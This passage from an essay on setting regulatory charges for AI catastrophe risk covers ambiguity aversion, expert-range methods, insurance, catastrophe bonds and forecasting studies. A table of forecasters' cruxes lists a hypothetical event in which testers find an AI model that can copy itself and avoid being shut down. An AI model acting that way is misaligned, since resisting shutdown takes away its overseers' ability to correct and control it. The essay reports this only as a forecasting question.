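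Some of the loading also has little to do with the people at risk. Kunreuther and colleagues note that managers' careers suffer if their company fails, and that managers can't spread this risk as shareholders can. They also warn that ambiguity may be counted twice, if an actuary raises the figure to allow for it and an underwriter, unaware of this, raises it again. The same could happen with AI if experts raise their estimates out of caution before the regulator adds her own loading.

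Ambiguity sometimes leads insurers to refuse coverage altogether. The six actuaries who refused to insure the risk had all received ambiguous versions. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk that experts disagreed about, perhaps at a higher price, but they tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. Some insurers have already begun to exclude AI from their policies.

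### Ambiguity in carbon prices

Climate economists have applied the same models to carbon prices, which governments already charge. Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal used the smooth model in 2013 to value cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists disagree about how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, so the three economists put rival published estimates into a standard economic model of climate change. Cutting emissions became more valuable as ambiguity aversion rose, and in some plausible cases the extra value was very large.

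In the climate model, the effect of ambiguity aversion depended on how quickly damage grows with temperature. If damage grows slowly, the rival estimates lead to similar costs and the disagreement hardly matters. If it grows steeply, the most pessimistic estimates imply ruinous losses, and the model gives those estimates extra weight. An AI regulator's estimates of expected loss already range from $100,000 to $20 billion, so her case is closer to the steep one.

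In a broader analysis in 2020, Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Peter Hansen calculated the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne, and separated out the part that comes from uncertainty. They distinguished chance variation within each model, doubt about which model to trust, and the possibility that every model is wrong. Their planner shifts weight towards the models in which emissions do the most harm, and in their numerical illustration uncertainty makes up a substantial part of the social cost. The third kind of uncertainty also matters for AI, since all seven experts could be wrong, but the panel's answers don't measure how far off they might be.

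### Belief and Plausibility

Bradley's nested sets rely on scientists to judge the evidence as a group. Lohn would ask each expert about the evidence separately and use the answers to replace a single probability with a range. The bottom of the range is Belief, the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen. The top is Plausibility, which is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. For the die with three unseen sides, the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 80% and the Belief in his innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness's accusation isn't evidence either way.

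Lohn's brief is about describing risks and doesn't set a charge, but a regulator could pick a point within the range:

probability = Belief + α × (Plausibility − Belief)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is her aversion to ignorance. Lohn's well-informed expert has a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%, so the charge on a $100 billion loss is $25 billion whatever α is. The expert with almost no evidence has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, so the charge is about $10 billion if α is 0.1 and about $50 billion if α is 0.5. Ignorance therefore raises the charge only if α is above 0.25, the probability that both experts stated.

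Ranges might also show that experts disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Lohn constructs a case where the sceptics and the worried group, whose probabilities are 0.1% and 25%, both have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics assign about half their weight to ignorance and the worried group almost all of it, so their Plausibilities are about 50% and 99.9%. The 250-fold difference in probability becomes a twofold difference in Plausibility. But the case shows only that this is arithmetically possible. Nobody asked the two groups how strong they thought the evidence was, and Lohn infers from their stated reasons that their Beliefs probably did differ.

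Combining experts' ranges requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20) and 68% for agreement on no catastrophe (0.85 × 0.80). The remaining 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts instead assign everything other than catastrophe to ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

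In that last case, the bottom of the range is higher than either expert's figure, because both rules treat the experts as separate sources of evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, for experts who have read the same articles, as most AI experts have. If the regulator considers both experts only 30% reliable, this method gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability.

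With the seven-expert panel, the regulator would still have a lot to decide. Suppose she treats every expert as 30% reliable and averages their ranges. Belief is then 1.1% and Plausibility 71%, so the charge could be anything from $1.1 billion to $71 billion. Nearly all of that spread comes from her choice of 30%. Asking the experts directly would give her better grounds for the range, though Lohn concedes that their answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

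### When more information raises the charge

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion leads people to turn down free information and abandon their own plans. The same problem can arise with a charge on AI. Suppose a model comes in two equally common versions, A and B. Experts know that one has a 4% chance of causing the $100 billion loss and the other has none, but not which is which. A regulator who hasn't checked which version a developer uses faces a risk of exactly 2%, so she charges $2 billion.

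Now suppose she can check for free which version it is. If she finds version A, its risk is either 4% or zero, so she charges $4 billion under the worst-case rule. She charges the same for version B, for the same reason. Checking doubles the charge whatever she finds, even though she learns nothing about the danger. If she used squaring, the charge would rise to $2.8 billion, and if she used the mean, it would stay at $2 billion.

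If the model is worth $3 billion to its developer, the regulator plans to allow its release but then blocks it after running a check, even though she knew beforehand that the check would make her do so. By her own standards, she would do better to skip the check. The developer also has a reason to hide which version it uses.

Defenders can cite Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who showed that a worst-case decision-maker stays consistent if her set of probabilities allows for what she will learn at each stage. Here, that would mean charging $4 billion from the start for a risk that everyone puts at 2%. The regulator could instead promise to keep the charge at $2 billion whatever the check shows. That works for one check, but to stay consistent in general she would need to anticipate every piece of information that might arrive.

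Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggested that people choose the urn with known odds out of a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where whoever offers an unclear bet may know something they don't. An AI developer often does know more about its model than the regulator, and it may choose which test results to publish, so the regulator's suspicion could be justified. But she can act on it by raising her estimate of the risk when a developer is secretive, without adding a separate penalty for ambiguity.

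### Whose aversion counts

The regulator's own dislike of ambiguity is a poor basis for a charge, since she may mainly fear blame. The attitudes of the people who would suffer the catastrophe are a better basis, but they vary. Given a choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, some people are indifferent and a few prefer the unknown one. In early pricing experiments, participants playing insurers were more averse to ambiguity than those playing customers, so a regulator who copied insurers' loadings might charge for more aversion than the public has.

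An ambiguity loading on AI alone would also be inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. American nuclear regulators use the mean estimate when they compare reactor risks with their goals. Charging AI developers $7.8 billion for an expected harm of $3.73 billion would push them to spend up to about twice as much to prevent a dollar of expected harm as an industry charged on the mean. A defender can reply that governments already spend more on dangers that people especially dread, and that people may value knowing the odds. That argument would be stronger with survey evidence on how much people would give up to replace a disputed risk of AI catastrophe with a known one of the same average size.

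The benefits of AI are ambiguous too. Suppose a model would help doctors contain epidemics, preventing 80% of the damage. Two equally credible forecasters put the chance of a $100 billion epidemic next year at 1% and 10%. At the mean forecast, the model's protection is worth $4.4 billion. If the regulator squares the two forecasts, as she did with the panel's estimates, it is worth $5.7 billion. A regulator who adds a loading for the danger from the model but not for the danger it would reduce will block some models that she would allow if she applied her rule to both. If the doubt is about whether the model would help doctors at all, ambiguity aversion lowers the value of the protection and strengthens the case for a high charge.

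## The case for charging without an agreed probability

All the charging rules so far start from the experts' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the published estimates are guesses, and that a government can't justify restricting people based on a guess. Someone who agrees but still wants developers to pay needs a way to set the charge without using the experts' estimates.

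### Why the estimates may be unfit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider what could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. Past frequencies can, if there are enough similar cases. Car insurers, for example, compare a driver with other drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they choose. People have compared human extinction by AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

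A reliable theory can also support a probability without many similar cases. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also doubt that a good record on other questions shows who is right about this one.

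These critics argue that a government owes the people who bear the cost of its policies an explanation, and that a hunch doesn't count as one. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies acting on forecasts. They also worry about multiplying hunches by enormous losses. If a regulator valued extinction at $1,000 trillion, an estimate of one in a million would produce a charge of $1 billion, and nobody could show that one in a million was a better estimate than one in a billion. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

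Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

Their argument is stronger for extinction than for the seven-expert panel's $100 billion loss. Large cyberattacks have already happened. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and that cyber insurance stayed profitable that year. Trout also suggests that published estimates of the worst cyber losses may differ by no more than about a factor of ten once they use the same definitions. There is less evidence about engineered epidemics and loss of control.

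A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that if nobody can tell how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But a developer that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

### The probability inside every fee

The main reply to anyone who wants to charge without a probability is that every fee already contains one. Rearranging the formula for the charge gives

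implied probability = fee ÷ loss

A flat fee of $50 million for a possible $100 billion loss is the right price if the yearly risk is 0.05%. Four of the seven experts would think it too low and three too high. A fee of zero is right only if the risk is zero, and even the most sceptical expert doesn't believe that. American insurers made this mistake with terrorism. Before September 2001, as Trout recounts, they typically covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

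The reply doesn't show that the regulator believes the implied probability. She may have set the fee at $50 million to cover a budget for inspectors and disease monitoring. But the developer still has the incentives of a firm facing a 0.05% risk.

Setting a fee directly has one advantage, because the same fee is consistent with many combinations of probability and loss. A fee of $100 million is right for a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, or a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion. People who disagree on the probability or the loss might still agree on the fee. The regulator can also ask experts only whether the risk is above or below the figure the fee implies, which is easier to answer. Economists call this break-even analysis, and it works well when almost all the experts give the same answer.

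Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates, but the seven experts on the panel disagree too much for that approach to produce a meaningful fee. The largest fee that none of them would call excessive is $100,000, which a developer who expects to earn $800 million from a model would hardly notice.

### Fees on a measurable exposure

A regulator can also base the fee on something measurable, such as the size of the activity. The United States did this with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 promised up to $500 million of government money after a reactor accident, on top of what private insurers would cover. In return, the owner paid $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of the reactor's thermal power, so officials only had to know that power to calculate the bill. The owner of a three-million-kilowatt reactor therefore paid $90,000 a year. If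 an accident would have used up the whole $500 million, that fee implied a yearly risk of 0.018%, or about one in 5,600.

An AI regulator might base the charge on revenue, the computing power used in training, or the amount of work customers give the model. At 1% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, the same as the charge based on the panel's median, and one with $1 billion would pay $10 million. The experts' disagreement about the risk would not affect any developer's share of the total.

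Two developers with the same revenue would pay the same fee even if one were far more careful. A developer that spent $300 million to cut its risk by four fifths would pay no less, so the fee would give it no financial reason to do the safety work. Trout makes this criticism of the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. He thinks such funds do nothing to encourage care and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

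Size is also a worse guide to danger for AI than for reactors. A more powerful reactor generally holds more radioactive material, but a small company with little revenue could publish the weights of a model that helps someone start an epidemic. The fee may still discourage companies from deploying models too widely. Trout thinks that even crude prices based on scale can improve how much of an activity a company does, as distinct from how carefully it does it.

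### Pricing prescribed scenarios

The US Treasury has a procedure for estimating the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the 2001 attacks, Congress set up a programme under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) quotes the 2024 scenario, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in the middle of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The description includes the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

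*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The terrorism scenarios described in AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, already include cyberattacks on cloud providers and data centres, so extending the exercise to AI would not be a large step.

However, the Treasury asks insurers only how much the attack would cost if it happened, so the exercise supplies the loss in the formula but not the probability. That would still help, because a regulator could replace the panel's assumed $100 billion with a researched figure. But to set a charge, she would have to multiply that figure by something. If she charged developers 0.1% of each scenario's cost, she would be treating every scenario as a one-in-a-thousand risk.

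Carpenter and colleagues include probabilities, but they argue that AI poses a deeper problem than unknown probabilities, because nobody can list all the events that need odds. In their scheme, one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and damage of each. Decision-makers summarise the results, and the process repeats. Their mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round moves some from the third group to the second, so the estimate of total risk covers more of what could go wrong than one based on past events alone.

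Suppose the first round produces a 0.1% risk of a $100 billion epidemic and a 0.5% risk of a $10 billion cyberattack. The developer's charge would be $150 million, with $100 million for the epidemic and $50 million for the cyberattack. If the next round added a 0.05% risk of a $200 billion power grid failure, the charge would rise to $250 million. New scenarios can only raise the charge unless the underwriters also lower their earlier estimates. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to do so sometimes, because writing out every step of a catastrophe can reveal how implausible it is.

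They also find that it is better to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. Someone who did both jobs might overrate the odds of a scenario because it was vivid, or write only about disasters that are easy to price.

The underwriters' probabilities would still be personal judgments, so the unreliability argument applies to them too. The scheme only partly addresses this problem, by tying each probability to a chain of events that outsiders can examine and criticise. If several underwriters gave very different odds for the same scenario, the regulator would again need a rule for combining them.

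### Letting insurers set the price

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer decide what to charge. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, contrasts insurers, which back their assessments with their own capital, with safety auditors, who have a conflict of interest because developers choose them.

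The best evidence for this approach comes from nuclear power. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated that premiums on American reactors implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time put the figure at one in 20,000. In 1992, a review of reactors' actual record found that the rate implied by the premiums was closer. But premiums also cover overheads, capital and a margin for ambiguity, so the insurers may have believed that accidents were rarer than one in 400, and the implied rate may have been closer partly because of the margin.

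Trout concludes that insurers price a recognised danger fairly well even when its probability is uncertain, but fail badly when a danger takes them by surprise. Terrorism cover cost nothing before September 2001 and became very expensive afterwards. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout adds that governments and markets did no better than insurers in 2001.

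The price also depends on the law. Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, so if courts would rarely hold the developer responsible, the premium will be low however dangerous the model is. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore warned California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers liable, up to a cap, for AI catastrophes whether or not they were careless. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without the cap.

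Trout would require the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. He would not let them buy it from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a developer that underestimates the risk would then set its own premium. He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force the insurance industry to pool its money and offer cover.

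*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, describes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. All three writers work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. A mutual gives each developer a reason to care about its rivals' mistakes, since the developer would help pay for them. But if all the members think the danger is small, they may agree on a premium that is too low. Trout would require the insurer to have a strong credit rating, partly so that it could resist pressure to undercharge.

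### The part that nobody will insure

Insurers told Trout that a few large companies might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Dividing that premium by the panel's $100 billion loss gives an implied probability of 0.018% to 0.03%, less than a third of the median. The premium may be an accurate price for the insurer's share of the loss, but nobody has priced the other $99.7 billion.

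Even that much cover may be hard to get. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from standard corporate liability policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, has published forms that exclude generative AI. These policies mostly cover ordinary business claims, such as a chatbot inventing a discount or defaming someone, but the insurers' deeper worry, that many claims will arise at once, also applies to catastrophes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to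 Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for government intervention to build a working market.

If the law requires an insurance policy that nobody sells, it works as a ban. The ban would stop safe models as well as dangerous ones, and the regulator would learn little about the probability of a catastrophe from insurers' refusal to sell.

Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* sets out how a developer could sell catastrophe bonds. Investors' money is held in safe assets while the developer pays them a regular sum, like an insurance premium, and they can lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurs. If they demanded $50 million a year above ordinary interest on a $1 billion bond, the implied annual probability of losing the whole sum would be at most 5%, since some of the payment rewards them for taking the risk. Trout, Koyejo and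 colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that such bonds can provide much of the cover. Someone has to set aside the full sum in advance, and in cyber insurance the bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover. Investors also know much less than the developer, so they would still need somebody to assess the risk.

Trout and colleagues look to the government to cover the largest losses. They cite the current arrangement for American nuclear reactors, in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The same arrangement for the panel's developer would leave the government with $86.5 billion of the $100 billion loss. The government could take on this risk for free, but to charge a fee it would need a probability, which Trout has proposed to get by surveying experts. Based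 on the seven experts' answers, the fee for the government's share would be about $87 million using the median probability and $3.2 billion using the mean.

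## Whether the highest and lowest estimates carry information

A regulator who bases the charge on the mean, an upper bound or an ambiguity-averse figure relies heavily on the panel's most worried expert, who may have seen something the others missed or may be wrong. A charge based on the geometric mean of odds raises the same question about the most sceptical expert. Nobody can check directly whether these experts are right, but researchers have tested whether people with extreme views abandon them in debate and how accurate their earlier predictions turned out to be.

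### What months of argument changed

If worried forecasters knew something that sceptics didn't, sharing it should have brought the two groups closer together. XPT participants had four months to exchange arguments, and the organisers rewarded persuasive ones, but neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if forecasters were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit that description, since their forecasts were extreme only for distant dates and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

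Ordinary forecasts for the next few years are only weak evidence against people who fear AI systems that don't exist yet, because someone who is right about those systems would also give ordinary near-term forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants in the tournament had probably never met the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them. He quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly.

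The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

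Their estimates barely moved. The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) by 2100 and finished with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The 250-fold gap that Lohn cites is between the starting figures. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited growing attention to AI from politicians and the public, and only one cited something learned about the argument itself. A regulator who charged less because of the lower figures would be relying on the policies she was deciding whether to adopt.

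The lowest sceptical estimate rose from one in a billion to one in a million. One sceptic had made a typing error in the first forecast, which may fully explain the rise. On the seven-expert panel, an error of that size by the most sceptical member would change the charge based on the mean by only about $14,000, but it would cut the charge based on the geometric mean of odds by more than half.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, so it can't show how far apart experts are in general. But it makes it unlikely that either side is unaware of the other's arguments.

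### What would change each side's mind

Participants also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would most change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas and made forecasts on a few dozen of them. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, first if the event happens and then if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
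|---|---|---|
| Testers find that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected researchers who work on controlling AI change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by more than 4% a year on average | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

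The event in the first row, which METR or a similar testing organisation would judge, was one of the most useful for reducing disagreement between the sides. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. The median sceptic gave the event a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

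Sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before worrying, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points affect every later estimate, and no test result due by 2030 can show which one is right.

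The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI had about a 90% chance of exceeding human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including misaligned AI halving the population. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for an annual charge because a 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.03% a year.

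### The wording of the question and the choice of respondents

An estimate carries little information if it depends on how the question is phrased. The XPT's two ways of asking the public about extinction gave medians that differ by a factor of 750,000, which is more than the factor of 200,000 between the seven-expert panel's highest and lowest estimates.

Part of the effect probably comes from the scale. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, whereas someone who has just read the odds of several very rare events has many small numbers in mind. Experts should be less susceptible to this, but they are probably not immune. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and one participant suspected that others were reluctant to go above the 10% that two well-known writers had given. A regulator can test for this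 by asking each expert twice, a few weeks apart, once in percentages and once alongside the odds of rare events. If an expert's answer changes a thousandfold, the regulator has good reason to give it less weight, whether it is high or low.

The estimates may also depend on who answers. In the XPT, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Their presence could have pushed the experts' estimates up, though some may have joined because they had already studied the danger and found it serious.

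Selection can distort the charge in either direction. If 900 of 1,000 researchers put a risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%, the mean is 3.9%. If 10% of the first group but 30% of the second reply to a survey, the survey's mean is 8.25%. A charge based on the mean would more than double, while the median would stay at 1%.

Missing sceptics distort the median more than the mean. Some of the people who think the danger negligible, or who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can estimate it, decline to give a number. If seven such people joined the seven-expert panel and all answered zero, the mean would fall by half, to 1.87%, but the median would fall from 0.1% to 0.00005%, and the charge based on it would be $50,000. To limit both problems, a regulator could draw names at random from a list of qualified people and pay them enough that nearly all take part.

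### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts.

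Forecasts made since then have also lagged. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five looked like a smaller advance than the percentages suggested.

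In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR, which runs the measurement, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists have raised their expectations in response. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their ten-point rating of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts did.

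These misses count in favour of people who expected fast progress, and we can estimate roughly how much. Suppose a regulator started by trusting the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters equally. On average, the experts gave the four AI results a probability about 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters did. If she treats the results as one piece of evidence, because a single surge of progress lay behind them all, her trust shifts to 72% for the experts and 28% for the superforecasters. Their median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, so the weighted mean rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, and the charge rises by a third. If the four results had been independent, the weighted mean would be almost 3%.

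The XPT's results don't support this calculation's assumption that people who foresaw the pace of AI also understand its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The domain experts also weren't better forecasters overall. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology as well as in AI, and their green technology forecasts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

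Neither finding is conclusive. The accuracy scores cover all 38 questions, and skill at forecasting AI in particular might still be related to good judgment about AI risk. The four AI questions are too few to tell. Some XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will help, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts at 9%.

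### Weighting experts by their record

A regulator could give better forecasters more weight by using a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Each expert answers extra questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall between the outer two figures about nine times in ten.

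Cooke's calibration score, between 0 and 1, measures how easily chance alone could explain an expert's departure from the expected pattern. Suppose there are ten questions. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the middle figure, scores 0.55. An expert with two true values below the range, two above it, and three on each side of the middle figure within it scores 0.10. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow, and therefore how informative, the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a minimum get no weight. If these two experts' ranges are equally informative, the second, who is overconfident, gets less than a fifth as much weight as the first.

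The method works best when the extra questions resemble the one that matters. For AI catastrophes, the available questions are about benchmarks and prices, and so far people's success on them has not been related to whether their risk estimates are high or low. If the weights are unrelated to the estimates, weighting does not change the mean on average, but it makes the mean depend on fewer people. Suppose only three members of the seven-expert panel pass the minimum and count equally. The charge is $370 million if they said 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and $8.4 billion if they said 0.1%, 5% and 20%.

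Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is too slow a way to test the experts' estimates, except at the very top of the range. Ten years without a catastrophe would remove most of the weight on the estimate of 20% a year, but the 1% estimate would take 69 such years to lose half its weight relative to the lowest estimate. No one could distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.001% in a lifetime.

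For such distant questions, the XPT's organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for correctly guessing other participants' answers. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. But a lone expert who had discovered a real danger would score badly unless she also knew that nobody else had noticed it.

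Trimming doesn't require forecasters' track records, but it assumes that an extreme answer is probably a mistake. That assumption worked well on the XPT's resolved questions as a whole, where the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, also beat the typical individual, partly because many of the questions asked about rare events that did not happen. The assumption would have failed on AI progress. When the median expert says 14% and the result is at least 33%, everyone who came close was in the upper half of the panel.

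Even a regulator who could pick out the best forecaster would remove only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Tying the charge to the pace of progress

Some of the spread comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance, and the regulator can observe the actual pace. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. That is a 12.5-fold difference, compared with fivefold for 2050 and 2100. Pace therefore matters most in the near term, which is the period an annual charge covers.

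It doesn't explain the whole spread, though, because a factor of 12.5 is about one order of magnitude and the seven-expert panel's answers span more than five. When the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level general AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, which is still a third of the AI experts' figure.

To use this, a regulator would ask every expert for two estimates, one for slow progress and one for rapid progress. She would publish a schedule of charges based on them and each year apply the charge that matched the progress observed so far. Suppose the seven-expert panel's mean of 3.73% averages over two equally likely cases that differ by the factor of 12.5. The mean would then be 0.55% under slow progress and 6.9% under rapid progress, and the developer would owe about $550 million in a slow year and $6.9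 billion in a rapid one.

Such an index would spare the regulator from estimating how likely rapid progress is, which is difficult to ask about. LEAP's organisers asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description, which is different from asking how likely each one is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and who expects the whole panel to agree on the outcome, could reasonably give 0% as a median forecast of the share who will choose it. The organisers revised their report after readers pointed out the confusion, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

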